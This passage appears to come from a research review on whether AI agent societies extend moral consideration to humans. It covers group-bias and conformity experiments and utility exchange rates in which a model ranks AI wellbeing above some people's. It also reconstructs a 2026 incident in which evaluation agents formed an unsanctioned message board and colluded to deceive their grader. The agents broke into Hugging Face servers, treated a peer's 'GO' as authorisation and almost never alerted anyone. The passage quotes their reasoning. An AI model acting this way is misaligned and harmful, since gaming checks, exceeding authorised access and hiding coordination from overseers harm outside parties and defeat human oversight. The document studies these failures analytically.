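| leaves it unchanged | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| raises it | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

An average of 4.67 lies between column 4, which gives the recipients 6 and −9, and column 5, which gives them 4 and −5. Like the boys in Tajfel's experiments, the agents made the recipients worse off overall to put their own side ahead. They favoured their own side most in the version where favouritism raised the total. Part of that extra bias may have been a preference for larger totals, which an agent could satisfy by favouring either recipient.

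When the other group was human, choices stayed close to the middle and did not differ significantly from choices between two members of one group. Judging by the reported standard errors, a bias of about half a column could have been detected in the first version, while a bias of almost a whole column might have gone undetected in the third. Even that would be far smaller than the four-column bias against other agents.

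Language models often prefer whichever option comes first, which could look like favouritism when the agent's own group is always in the first row. Wang and colleagues swapped the rows in the second version, and the pattern was the same.

Over the trials, agents increasingly favoured their own group when the other group was also made up of agents. Wang and colleagues attribute this to agents reflecting on earlier trials and storing the results in memory. When the other group was human, the agents' choices instead became more like those made within a single group. However, these agents had no examples of others treating humans badly, and Chen's scripted histories suggest that such examples could matter a great deal.

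### Why the favouritism disappeared

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to two separate influences. They think models absorb favouritism from human writing as an implicit habit, but also learn an explicit norm of restraint towards humans in training, which suppresses the habit when an agent recognises a person. They found that the bias returned when agents doubted that the others were human. If their explanation is right, the norm protects people only while agents believe them to be human, and an agent that deals with strangers through text may have little evidence of whether they are.

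The agents' roles suggest another explanation. Each agent's profile described it as a boarding-school pupil with a name, an age and a personality. Tajfel's first participants were schoolboys, and descriptions of his experiments are probably common in training text, so the agents may have been acting out a familiar story. One agent chose 19 points for its own side and −14 for the other because, it said, it wanted to support "my classmate in Group A". For an agent in this role, humans are not clearly an out-group, because pupils are human too. The human label may have made the division between "us" and "them" less clear without invoking any norm about people. The return of the bias also fits this explanation, since an agent that doubted the others were human could have been acting out the original story of two groups of pupils again.

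A model might also be fair to a human group because it suspects that someone is testing how AI treats people. But doubt about whether the humans were real made the agents less fair. This is some evidence against that explanation, since an agent with such doubts has, if anything, more reason to suspect an experiment.

The expectation of getting points in return doesn't easily explain the change. According to the prompt, each agent's result would depend on how others divided points, so an agent might favour its group in the hope that its group would favour it. But it would have the same reason to do so when the other group was human. Fear of retaliation is also an unlikely explanation, because recipients never learned who had divided the points.

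Any informative description of the other group might have had the same effect, since "Group B" conveys nothing about its members. The agents also formed two groups in one condition and a single group in the other, so the label was not the only difference. A better comparison would keep the groups the same and describe the outsiders as humans, another company's AI agents or members of some unrelated category.

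If restraint towards humans comes from the later stages of training, models should show less of it before those stages. The sentence test by Hu and colleagues offers some support for this, since nearly all models without those stages favoured "us" over "them", but only some further-trained models did. Running the point-division task on one model before and after its later training would be more informative.

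On present evidence, a learned norm about humans is plausible but not established, and the experiment covers only one small model. Of the three measures of moral consideration, the result is mainly relevant to refraining from harm, because favouritism in two of the versions can leave the other group with negative points. The experiment doesn't test whether agents would give something up, because they had no option to keep points. Chen found that a bare label has much less effect when agents have that option.

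### Whose answers models accept

The conformity study by Soffer and colleagues also compared AI and human participants. The researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly before it saw the seven other answers. In this part of the study, the model's instructions described it as an AI assistant in a group with other AI assistants and humans. The table shows how often the 12 models switched to the wrong answer.

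| Other participants | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| seven wrong, no labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| seven wrong AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| seven wrong humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| six wrong AI assistants, one correct AI assistant | 16.9% | 6.7% |
| six wrong AI assistants, one correct human | 20.0% | 6.9% |

The increase for AI assistants was statistically significant, but the decrease for humans was not. Reasoning reduced the gap between the two from 5.6 to 0.7 percentage points. An AI label had little more effect than an arbitrary one. When seven members of the model's own colour group were wrong, it followed them in 16.4% of trials.

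Models conformed to wrong answers from humans much more often than to wrong answers from other outsiders. Conformity fell to 4.2% when the wrong answers came from the other colour group, and to 6.9% when they came from GPT models, a rival family to the model under test. Since "GPT" is an informative label, the second result is some evidence that informative labels don't always protect outsiders from being discounted.

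Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have taught models to take people's input seriously, which would keep them from applying the usual discount to human answers. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that participants without labels were human. The human label would then have added no information, and explaining the result would not require a special rule about people. Under both explanations, AI assistants keep a small advantage over humans when models answer immediately.

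That advantage could matter when a person is outnumbered. Suppose several AI reviewers approve a change to a program, a human reviewer objects, and an AI agent decides what to do. In the experiment, models that answered immediately followed the wrong AI majority more often when a human gave the right answer (20.0%) than when nobody did (17.4%). The human's answer seems to have increased their errors, perhaps by drawing attention to the distinction between AI and humans. When the models reasoned first, the human's answer slightly reduced the error rate, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

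Claims of safety could put an objector at a greater disadvantage. In a separate part of the study, the researchers labelled some participants "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others as lacking that status. A model with a safety label followed a wrong majority with the same label in 23.5% of trials. The rate was 35.8% when one participant without the label gave the right answer. All the participants were presented as AI systems, so it is uncertain whether models would dismiss an unlabelled human as easily, though a person who objected among certified agents would be in a similar position.

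These results bear only indirectly on the third measure, heeding or informing those affected. The questions had objectively correct answers and nobody's welfare depended on them, so a model that rejected a wrong answer from seven people was being accurate rather than inconsiderate. To heed a bystander's objection, an agent must also treat the possible harm to that person as a reason to stop. The experiment used scripted participants, single exchanges and open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so it can't show how a running society of agents would respond to a person who kept objecting.

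### A preference for AI-written text

In Soffer's experiment, the models' input identified which participants were human. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested models' choices when the writing itself was the only clue. They collected descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions from information about the same items. Each model was then given a human version and an AI version, without being told who had written them, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

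People may also prefer AI-written text if it is better, so the researchers asked 13 research assistants to make the same kind of choice. The table shows how often models and people chose the AI version.

| Item | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

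The gap was widest for products, where models overwhelmingly chose GPT-4's descriptions and people mostly chose the human-written ones. There was almost no gap for films described by GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a bias against humans, possibly a halo effect in which AI prose leads a model to favor whatever the text describes.

That interpretation depends on the research assistants' choices fairly measuring quality. Only six people judged each kind of item, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary. People and models might also look for different things in a description. For example, polished sales prose that a model reads as a complete list of features may put off a shopper. Such a difference could still harm human sellers, but it would not mean that models favour AI as a group.

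*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses 21,828 choices from the study to test whether models prefer their own writing most, as might be expected if they were loyal to their own kind. It compares how often a model chose its own text over a human's with how often it chose another model's text over a human's, after adjusting for the fact that some models write more appealing text and some choose AI text more often in general. For products, models chose their own text over a human's 78.8% of the time on average, and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so a large preference for a model's own prose is unlikely in these data. The models share a preference for AI text, perhaps because they trained on similar text.

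In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied employers that use language models to screen job applications. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had generated themselves to those by humans or other models, even when content quality was controlled. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. The contrast with Żatuchin's result suggests that self-preference depends on the task or on how researchers measure it. Applicants who write without AI could lose an interview because of either kind of preference.

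Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could spread, neither of which would require an agent to have any view about humans. If AI systems remain assistants, people may have to pay for a good model to write for them, or lose out to those who do. If agents come to trade mostly with one another, people who do their own writing could gradually lose their place in the market.

For this reason, the study is relevant to harm but hardly to moral consideration. A model that isn't told that a person wrote a description can't give that person's interests any weight. The study also shows a gap in the protection that Wang and colleagues found, because the human label can limit favouritism only when the agent's input includes it. Telling the model who wrote each text in the same pairs would show whether identifying the human writer changes its choice.

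### Trading human welfare against AI welfare

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put the comparison between humans and AI to models as a choice between outcomes. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more consistently a model prefers it. Some outcomes involved different quantities of the same good, such as years of healthy life for a particular person or AI system. For each good X, the researchers fitted the curve

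U_X(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity, a determines how quickly utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. The value of a and b can differ between goods. An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another.

As an invented example, suppose the curves for a person's wellbeing and an AI's wellbeing both have a = 1, but b is 0.7 higher for the AI. One unit of wellbeing for the AI then counts as much as e^0.7, or about two, units for the person. If the gap in b were 2.3, the rate would be about ten to one. Because the gap appears in an exponent, modest changes in a model's choices can produce large exchange rates.

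According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people. These rankings would be worrying if they guided real decisions, but it is doubtful that they reveal much. It is unclear what a year of healthy life means for an AI system, so the model may have been comparing something concrete with something close to meaningless. The model may also have had reasons to rank those particular people low, so ranking an AI above them doesn't show that it ranks AI above humans in general. And a choice between two outcomes can depend on what each would imply about the wider world, as well as on how much the beings involved matter.

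The rates also vary with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes. The models chose between outcomes either with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and they could reason before choosing. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks (average correlation 0.96). In every task, models put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt.

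Finer comparisons were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was 3.68. When writing a school essay, this model ranked preventing changes to an AI's values or workings above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

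School essays usually argue a position, so Claude's ranking in that setting may have been what it predicted such an essay should contain. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The distinction may not matter to the people affected if the model acts on the ranking either way. But the results make it hard to say that a model places a fixed value on human welfare. They also show that omitting the task does not reveal a model's underlying values, since the rankings produced without one were among the most unusual of the five settings.

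The new study's five models did not include GPT-4o, so it doesn't directly test GPT-4o's ranking of itself above an American. It does weaken the general claim that exchange rates are stable properties of a model. The finding of a broad priority for human life held up, which suggests that a norm formed in an agent society would have to compete with a fairly robust priority.

These choices bear more directly than the other experiments on whether an AI would give something up, because its own interests are among the options. But the choices are hypothetical, so a model loses nothing by choosing a human life over its own continued operation and harms nobody by choosing the reverse.

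### Real people and real sacrifices

Experiments with real people in Coins and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fill only part of this gap, because the agents in Coins couldn't tell people from other agents, and GPT-5.2's human partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma could retaliate.

A more decisive experiment would have an agent divide something with a real person who could neither repay nor punish it. The agent would make the same decision about an AI recipient with an equal need. Researchers would test both decisions before the agent had any history and again after it had spent many rounds interacting with other agents. A separate copy of the agent would make each decision, so that one answer did not influence the next. Suppose the gift to the person fell from five units to three after those rounds, while the gift to the AI recipient rose from four to six. A general decline in generosity could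 not explain the smaller gift to the person. If both gifts fell by two, the agent would have become less generous, but not toward humans in particular.

The units would also have to matter to the agent. Points in a prompt have no use outside the game, so a model can give them away as easily as it can promise to. Computing time that the agent needs for its own task would be a better test, because giving some of it to a person would leave the agent less able to finish that task.

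## Agent societies observed outside the laboratory

Agents in most of the experiments could not affect anyone outside the game. In 2026, two large populations of agents interacted in settings where they could affect people outside the group. One used Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. The other formed by accident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages and many of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems. Nobody designed either case as an experiment, so the reasons for the agents' behavior are much harder to establish than in a study like Chen's.

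### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks for its owner over long periods. Within days the site listed about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found that only about 17,000 people owned them, and that a flaw in the site let anyone post under an agent's name.

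Far fewer agents were active. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted 6,159 in the platform's first three and a half days. About 93% of their comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of widely shared templates. The agents had so little repeated interaction that Moltbook was barely an agent society in its first days.

Agents on Moltbook enforced some norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of posts urged other agents to do something, such as run a command. These posts were more likely than others to get replies warning of risk. Such warnings could protect an agent's owner, whose files and accounts the agent can reach. But developers train language models to be cautious about risky instructions, so the agents probably had this norm before they joined Moltbook.

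Holtz also found the phrase "my human" in 9.4% of messages. An agent's human is its owner, who gives it tasks and can switch it off. The phrase therefore describes a working relationship, and an agent's affection for its owner or complaints about them are poor evidence of how it would treat a stranger.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign that agents on Moltbook became more alike through contact, as they should have if they were learning norms from one another. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents kept their own vocabulary and topics and hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with. No agent had lasting influence over the rest. Agents on Moltbook gained nothing by agreeing, unlike those in the naming game.

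There is also serious doubt about how much of the content came from agents. Moltbook attracted attention mainly because agents seemed to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to test whether agents had started such phenomena on their own. An OpenClaw agent left alone visits the site at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Of six phenomena that spread widely, none began with a clearly autonomous agent, and three began with accounts that posted irregularly. Even an account that posts regularly may reflect its owner's wishes, because owners write the instructions that give an agent its personality. Both the hostile and the friendly posts are therefore weak evidence about agents.

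Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders.

### A message board among isolated agents

The incident at OpenAI is better documented because investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

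*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

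The board began when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents, many of them also stuck on impossible tasks, had posted almost 1,200 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but believed the grader would check how they had found the answers. They called an agent that had already seen its answer "poisoned", because they expected the grader to disqualify it. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to deceive the grader, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for information about it. The grader actually checked only the answer, so the agents could have had full marks at any time and gained nothing from the intrusion.

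### Holds, vetoes and commitments

The agents quickly developed ways of addressing one another. One example is the mailbox, which is only a convention that messages to a particular agent go in a separate place. An agent announced the first one on 9 July but received no messages in it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it.

Under other rules, agents were expected to restrain themselves. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to object to a plan, or GO to release others to act. Some shared files had an owner, and only the owner was supposed to change them. Wijk and colleagues describe a team in which the owner of an important file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up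 how long a colleague had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

Compliance varied. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored several requests to pause and was blocking everyone else's work. Agents enforced these rules mostly by complaining, reminding others or undoing their actions, so few of the rules would count as norms under NormGym's stricter definition, though they fit the broader one.

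Agents also needed to know who had issued a command. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Others then began signing important messages with digital keys, which showed that messages signed with the same key came from the same agent. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so a message that only appeared to carry authority could be enough to make an agent act.

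Agents also treated commitments as reasons to act. Some sought volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it was already poisoned and had no score left to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of agents. It added, "please honor commit". The volunteer noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining time but concluded that "continuity and fairness says go". Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

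### Giving up a task for the collective

Agents often referred to everyone on the board as "peers" or "the collective". They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their time ran out. The agent that started the board left its findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

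The clearest sacrifices came from agents that risked their own runs. In one case, an agent tested a method that might crash it beyond recovery, and its record ends right after the test. The other agents waited for a report, concluded after several minutes that the loss was permanent, and told everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, an organiser authorised an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed.

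An agent whose run is about to end can't receive anything in return, so its behavior at that point comes close to the test of motives that Perrault and Wilder proposed. Several agents still left behind devices that would send information to the board after the agents had stopped. One said that this was no use to itself but would help the "shared pool", and added, "Still add." Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades on the board and noticed no agents using others' work without contributing.

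The sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed themselves poisoned, and these agents expected to fail anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated until others urged it on with "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It then decided that its "utility" was probably near zero, so sacrifice was "rational". Agents with more to lose could be less willing. The agent that first suggested the devices had set up one of its own, but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer because the device might have spoiled the result. By then, others had tried the idea at their own risk.

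Helping peers was also not the main reason agents joined the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared infrastructure | 66 |
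| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, the collective or reciprocity | 21 |

Most agents appear to have joined to try to pass their own tasks, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

### What happened to the outsiders

Hugging Face and its staff had taken no part in the board, and the board's rules did little for them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own programs on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging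 Face's staff had to contain the intrusion and work out whose data it had affected. The agents also used a computing environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and a user's account at a third company.

The agents' rules mostly protected their work from interference by one another. One agent found a way into a cloud computing service, checked the board, saw no hold that covered it, and concluded that it was free to look around. The agent treated a rule that restrained agents in their dealings with one another as permission to intrude on the service's owners, who had no say in what the board prohibited.

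OpenAI describes a similar case, in which an agent planned to run a program on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as "authorization" and continued, though neither agent had the right to authorise running the program.

The veto did protect one outsider. An agent that wanted access to a private dataset considered emailing its owner. It worried that the email might manipulate a "real researcher", and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access, and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that objected appears under the same name as a leading participant in the intrusion. It blocked an unwanted email to one person, yet it helped break into a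 company that many people relied on. Perhaps the agent gave more consideration to an identifiable person than to a company's servers, or perhaps training had taught the model to recognise this kind of manipulation.

Another agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but kept using its unauthorised access. Wijk and colleagues found other small changes like this, but concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

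### How many agents objected

The published counts differ partly because they measure different things. Wijk and colleagues scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unintended. They found that agents often acknowledged this, but they give no total. They found no agent that believed the intrusion was part of its task. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the events for a general audience, counts at least 20 agents that asked themselves whether they should take part in the intrusion or in other cheating or hacking. That is less than 2% of the roughly 1,200 agents, but it is a minimum that includes only agents that raised the question explicitly, so it does not show that the rest saw nothing wrong.

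Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided to stay out entirely because it recognised the activity as malicious. OpenAI writes that "some agents" walked away and quotes two, one of which called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, which would be the strongest intervention on behalf of outsiders in either account. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already active on the board joined the intrusion, so at most about 50 of them stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else rather than refusing.

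Even fewer agents considered alerting people or reporting the activity. An automated search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, returned ten possible cases. Wijk and colleagues judged three to six of them genuine, while the website counts three. According to both, no agent tried to warn people. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. One noted that it had no user to notify. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

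Of the three signs of moral consideration, informing those affected was therefore absent, and restraint appeared in a handful of cases. Agents that refused gave up a possible advantage for the sake of outsiders, but far more agents took risks for their peers.

The agents were not necessarily hostile to people. They reasoned mostly about the grader, their tasks and one another, and seldom about hiding from humans. The clearest examples of hiding were attempts to make their activity look harmless to Hugging Face. This resembles the experiments in which people favoured their own group without wishing to harm others, although the harm here was real.

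### Did the board cause it?

One explanation is that the board gave agents a group to belong to, and loyalty to the group overrode their concern for others. One agent reasoned that the intrusion was outside its intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reference to peers fits the laboratory findings on conformity, but the agent also cited the impossibility of the task.

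OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Agents with a lot of time and no legitimate way to succeed had a strong reason to look for other ways. This explains the cheating, and much of the intrusion, without any loyalty to a group. It explains less well why some agents hurt their own chances of success in order to help others, unless they believed those chances were already gone.

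Another explanation is training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and to communicate with them through an approved tool, and it believes that the habit of communicating without permission grew out of this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious unauthorised communication became more common over time. Agents were leaving notes for one another as early as May. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, also stresses that OpenAI was training the model to collaborate and to keep trying when a task seems impossible.

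If so, the willingness to help peers may have come from the models' weights, while the detailed rules came from the board. The dates support this. OpenAI wiped an earlier board in early July, so the agents that started again on 8 July could not read its messages and had to invent mailboxes and signatures themselves. Yet they needed very little encouragement to begin cooperating, and many were excited to discover that other agents existed. Agents with the same customs but different training might have treated both peers and outsiders differently.

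Agents may also have mistaken messages on the board for instructions, a possibility that Wijk and colleagues raise. OpenAI concludes that its models were not careful enough about whom they worked with. If agents obeyed any confident message, they were showing obedience rather than loyalty, which would explain why a single GO could remove an agent's doubts. A message telling agents to protect outsiders might then also have worked. The veto of the email is a small example of this.

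The evaluation was unusual because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had switched off some of the safeguards its public products use. In later tests on the same evaluation, giving the models the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. The agents' treatment of outsiders thus depended heavily on how they were set up before they met one another. It is uncertain whether the same instructions would have the same effect among hundreds of persuasive peers.

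*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) is more sceptical, arguing that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that "cheating" and "hacking" are the wrong words for this. Higgins is right that talk of swarms and civilisations can make ordinary problem-solving sound like a conspiracy, and that much of the responsibility lies with the company. But poor restrictions explain only why the agents were able to reach Hugging Face. Several of them recognised that nobody had authorised the intrusion and continued, and this is the behaviour that bears on moral consideration.

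### Gaps in the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating events from 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or the period after 13 July, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

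Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They checked samples by hand but expect that some errors remain. The counts of refusals and doubts are probably less reliable than the counts of messages, because a model that adopts an agent's point of view might describe the agent as more altruistic towards its peers, or more troubled by what it was doing, than it was.

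The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why they acted. A model that writes about fairness before honouring a promise may be acting out of fairness, or may be producing the sort of sentence that usually precedes such a decision. The behaviour itself is better established. The investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely sender among the agents whose transcripts they had.

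The incident is a single uncontrolled case, but it disproves the claim that agents that help one another, keep promises and take risks for their group will necessarily treat outsiders the same way. It can't show how often such agents would fail to do so, or whether these agents would have treated Hugging Face better had they never met. OpenAI started tens of thousands of other test agents, and the majority that never used the board offer a partial comparison. Researchers could take those given the same impossible tasks and the same amount of time, and count how many intruded on an outside company or stopped to consider it. The comparison would be imperfect because agents usually found the board while they were already looking for a way to cheat.

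## Proposals for norms that include humans

The agents in the July incident worked out detailed rules for dealing with one another but hardly any for dealing with outsiders. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this outcome. The proposals differ mainly in whether they would protect humans through an upbringing among other agents, the threat of sanctions, a written text, or training and policing of a whole population.

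### Raising agents in simulated societies

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes raising AI agents in simulated worlds until they care about one another, and expects that care to extend to people too. A simbox (simulation sandbox) is a closed world whose agents don't know anyone is watching. "LOVE" stands for learning others' values or empowerment, where empowerment roughly means having many future options.

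Cannell's agents would at first seek empowerment for themselves, which gives them a reason to explore and learn. To get anything done among others, they would also have to predict what others want, so they would build models of others' goals. The designers would connect these models to the agents' own goals, so that by the end of their development the agents work to empower others.

Finding the right part of the network to connect is difficult because nobody knows in advance where a network will store its models of other minds. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with crude inborn detectors. These simple circuits respond to roughly the right thing and are active at the same moments as the better concept that the brain learns later, which allows the brain to link the two. As a shortcut, engineers could train some early agents, locate the circuits that represent others' goals,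 and build copies of those circuits into the next generation.

Cannell wants the agents to empower "external agency" in general, which includes other AIs in the simulation and humans outside it. An agent that learned this general form of care would not need separate training to care about humans. But the same tests would also be passed by an agent that cared only about villagers with bodies and troubles like its own, until it met someone different.

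Human judges would score how the agents treat one another, and the agents would never see the scores. In the final test, the most successful agent in a fantasy world acquires great magical powers. It can give up its life to resurrect and empower all the other agents, or it can keep permanent power to their detriment. Magic stands in for technology, and the agents would know nothing about computers, so they would have no reason to suspect a simulation. The worlds would also need to lack religions that promise a reward after death for kindness, because a believer might be kind for the reward.

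This problem is worse for today's language models, which often recognise when they are in an experiment. Cannell proposes keeping agents from learning that such tests exist, but this is not possible for a model trained on the internet.

The proposal is a design without results. In his replies to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, included in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Cannell calls testing and improving these mechanisms in simulations "much of the big research project". Byrnes expects the human instincts behind altruism to be harder to reproduce than Cannell does. He guesses that they involve perhaps 30 separate inborn reactions, where Cannell might expect five.

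Byrnes also objects to empowerment as a goal. An AI whose goal is to give people as many options as possible has a reason to stop them from using those options. Someone who spends their savings on a garden has fewer options, but may be glad of the garden. Cannell replies that designers could set a date after which the AI no longer cares how people use their options, and could have it learn people's short-term wishes directly. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would remove this particular problem, provided the AI's goal stayed stable.

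### The dispute over kindness

Cannell is optimistic partly because evolution produced minds that sometimes sacrifice their own interests to help others, so engineers should be able to produce such minds too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues against this kind of hope in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Soares first states the case for it, which is that people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so really caring is an advantage, and that sociopaths have not taken over the human population.

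Soares then argues that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but that other traits could serve the same purpose, like a record of honesty or a mind that others can easily read. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how far people adopt another's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. These details would probably differ in a very different mind, and people might not recognise the result as kindness.

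Empathy may depend on a quirk of the human brain. If people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, then imagining someone else's pain can easily produce something like pain. An AI that models humans separately from itself would lack this link. Finally, an agent that examines its own goals may change them. Suppose it is kind only when its camera shows a smiling person. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might extend the kindness to people it can't see, or discard it altogether.

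Reinforcement-learning experiments support the point about substitutes. Agents that shared a supply of apples preserved it by shooting one another, and agents valued another player's reward only when designers had built that in. A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. Human ancestors lived near others with similar strategies, which made some cooperation worthwhile, but a powerful AI would have little reason to treat its actions as correlated with humans' actions.

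Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the discussion of a later post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano accepts that concern for others doesn't arise automatically, but thinks AI systems may well have a little of it. He argues that people care slightly about the wishes of creatures too weak to affect them, and would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to those creatures. He adds that humans are the only comparable minds anyone has observed, so there is little reason to be confident that this trait is rare.

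Christiano argues that a long list of accidents that made humans kind does not show that kindness is rare, because other minds will have their own accidents and some of those will also push toward kindness. Obvious candidates in language models are that they learn to imitate humans and that their training rewards them for treating people well. Christiano concedes that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, while developers keep training models as they become more capable, so kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious handicap in that training.

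Soares answers that an AI with a slight desire to satisfy people's preferences could still ruin them, for instance by granting wishes they had not thought through. Christiano replies that most people who wanted to help a weaker creature would notice that it disliked the help and try something else. Another participant asks why an AI with a little kindness would not also have a little of other human traits, such as pleasure in power over others.

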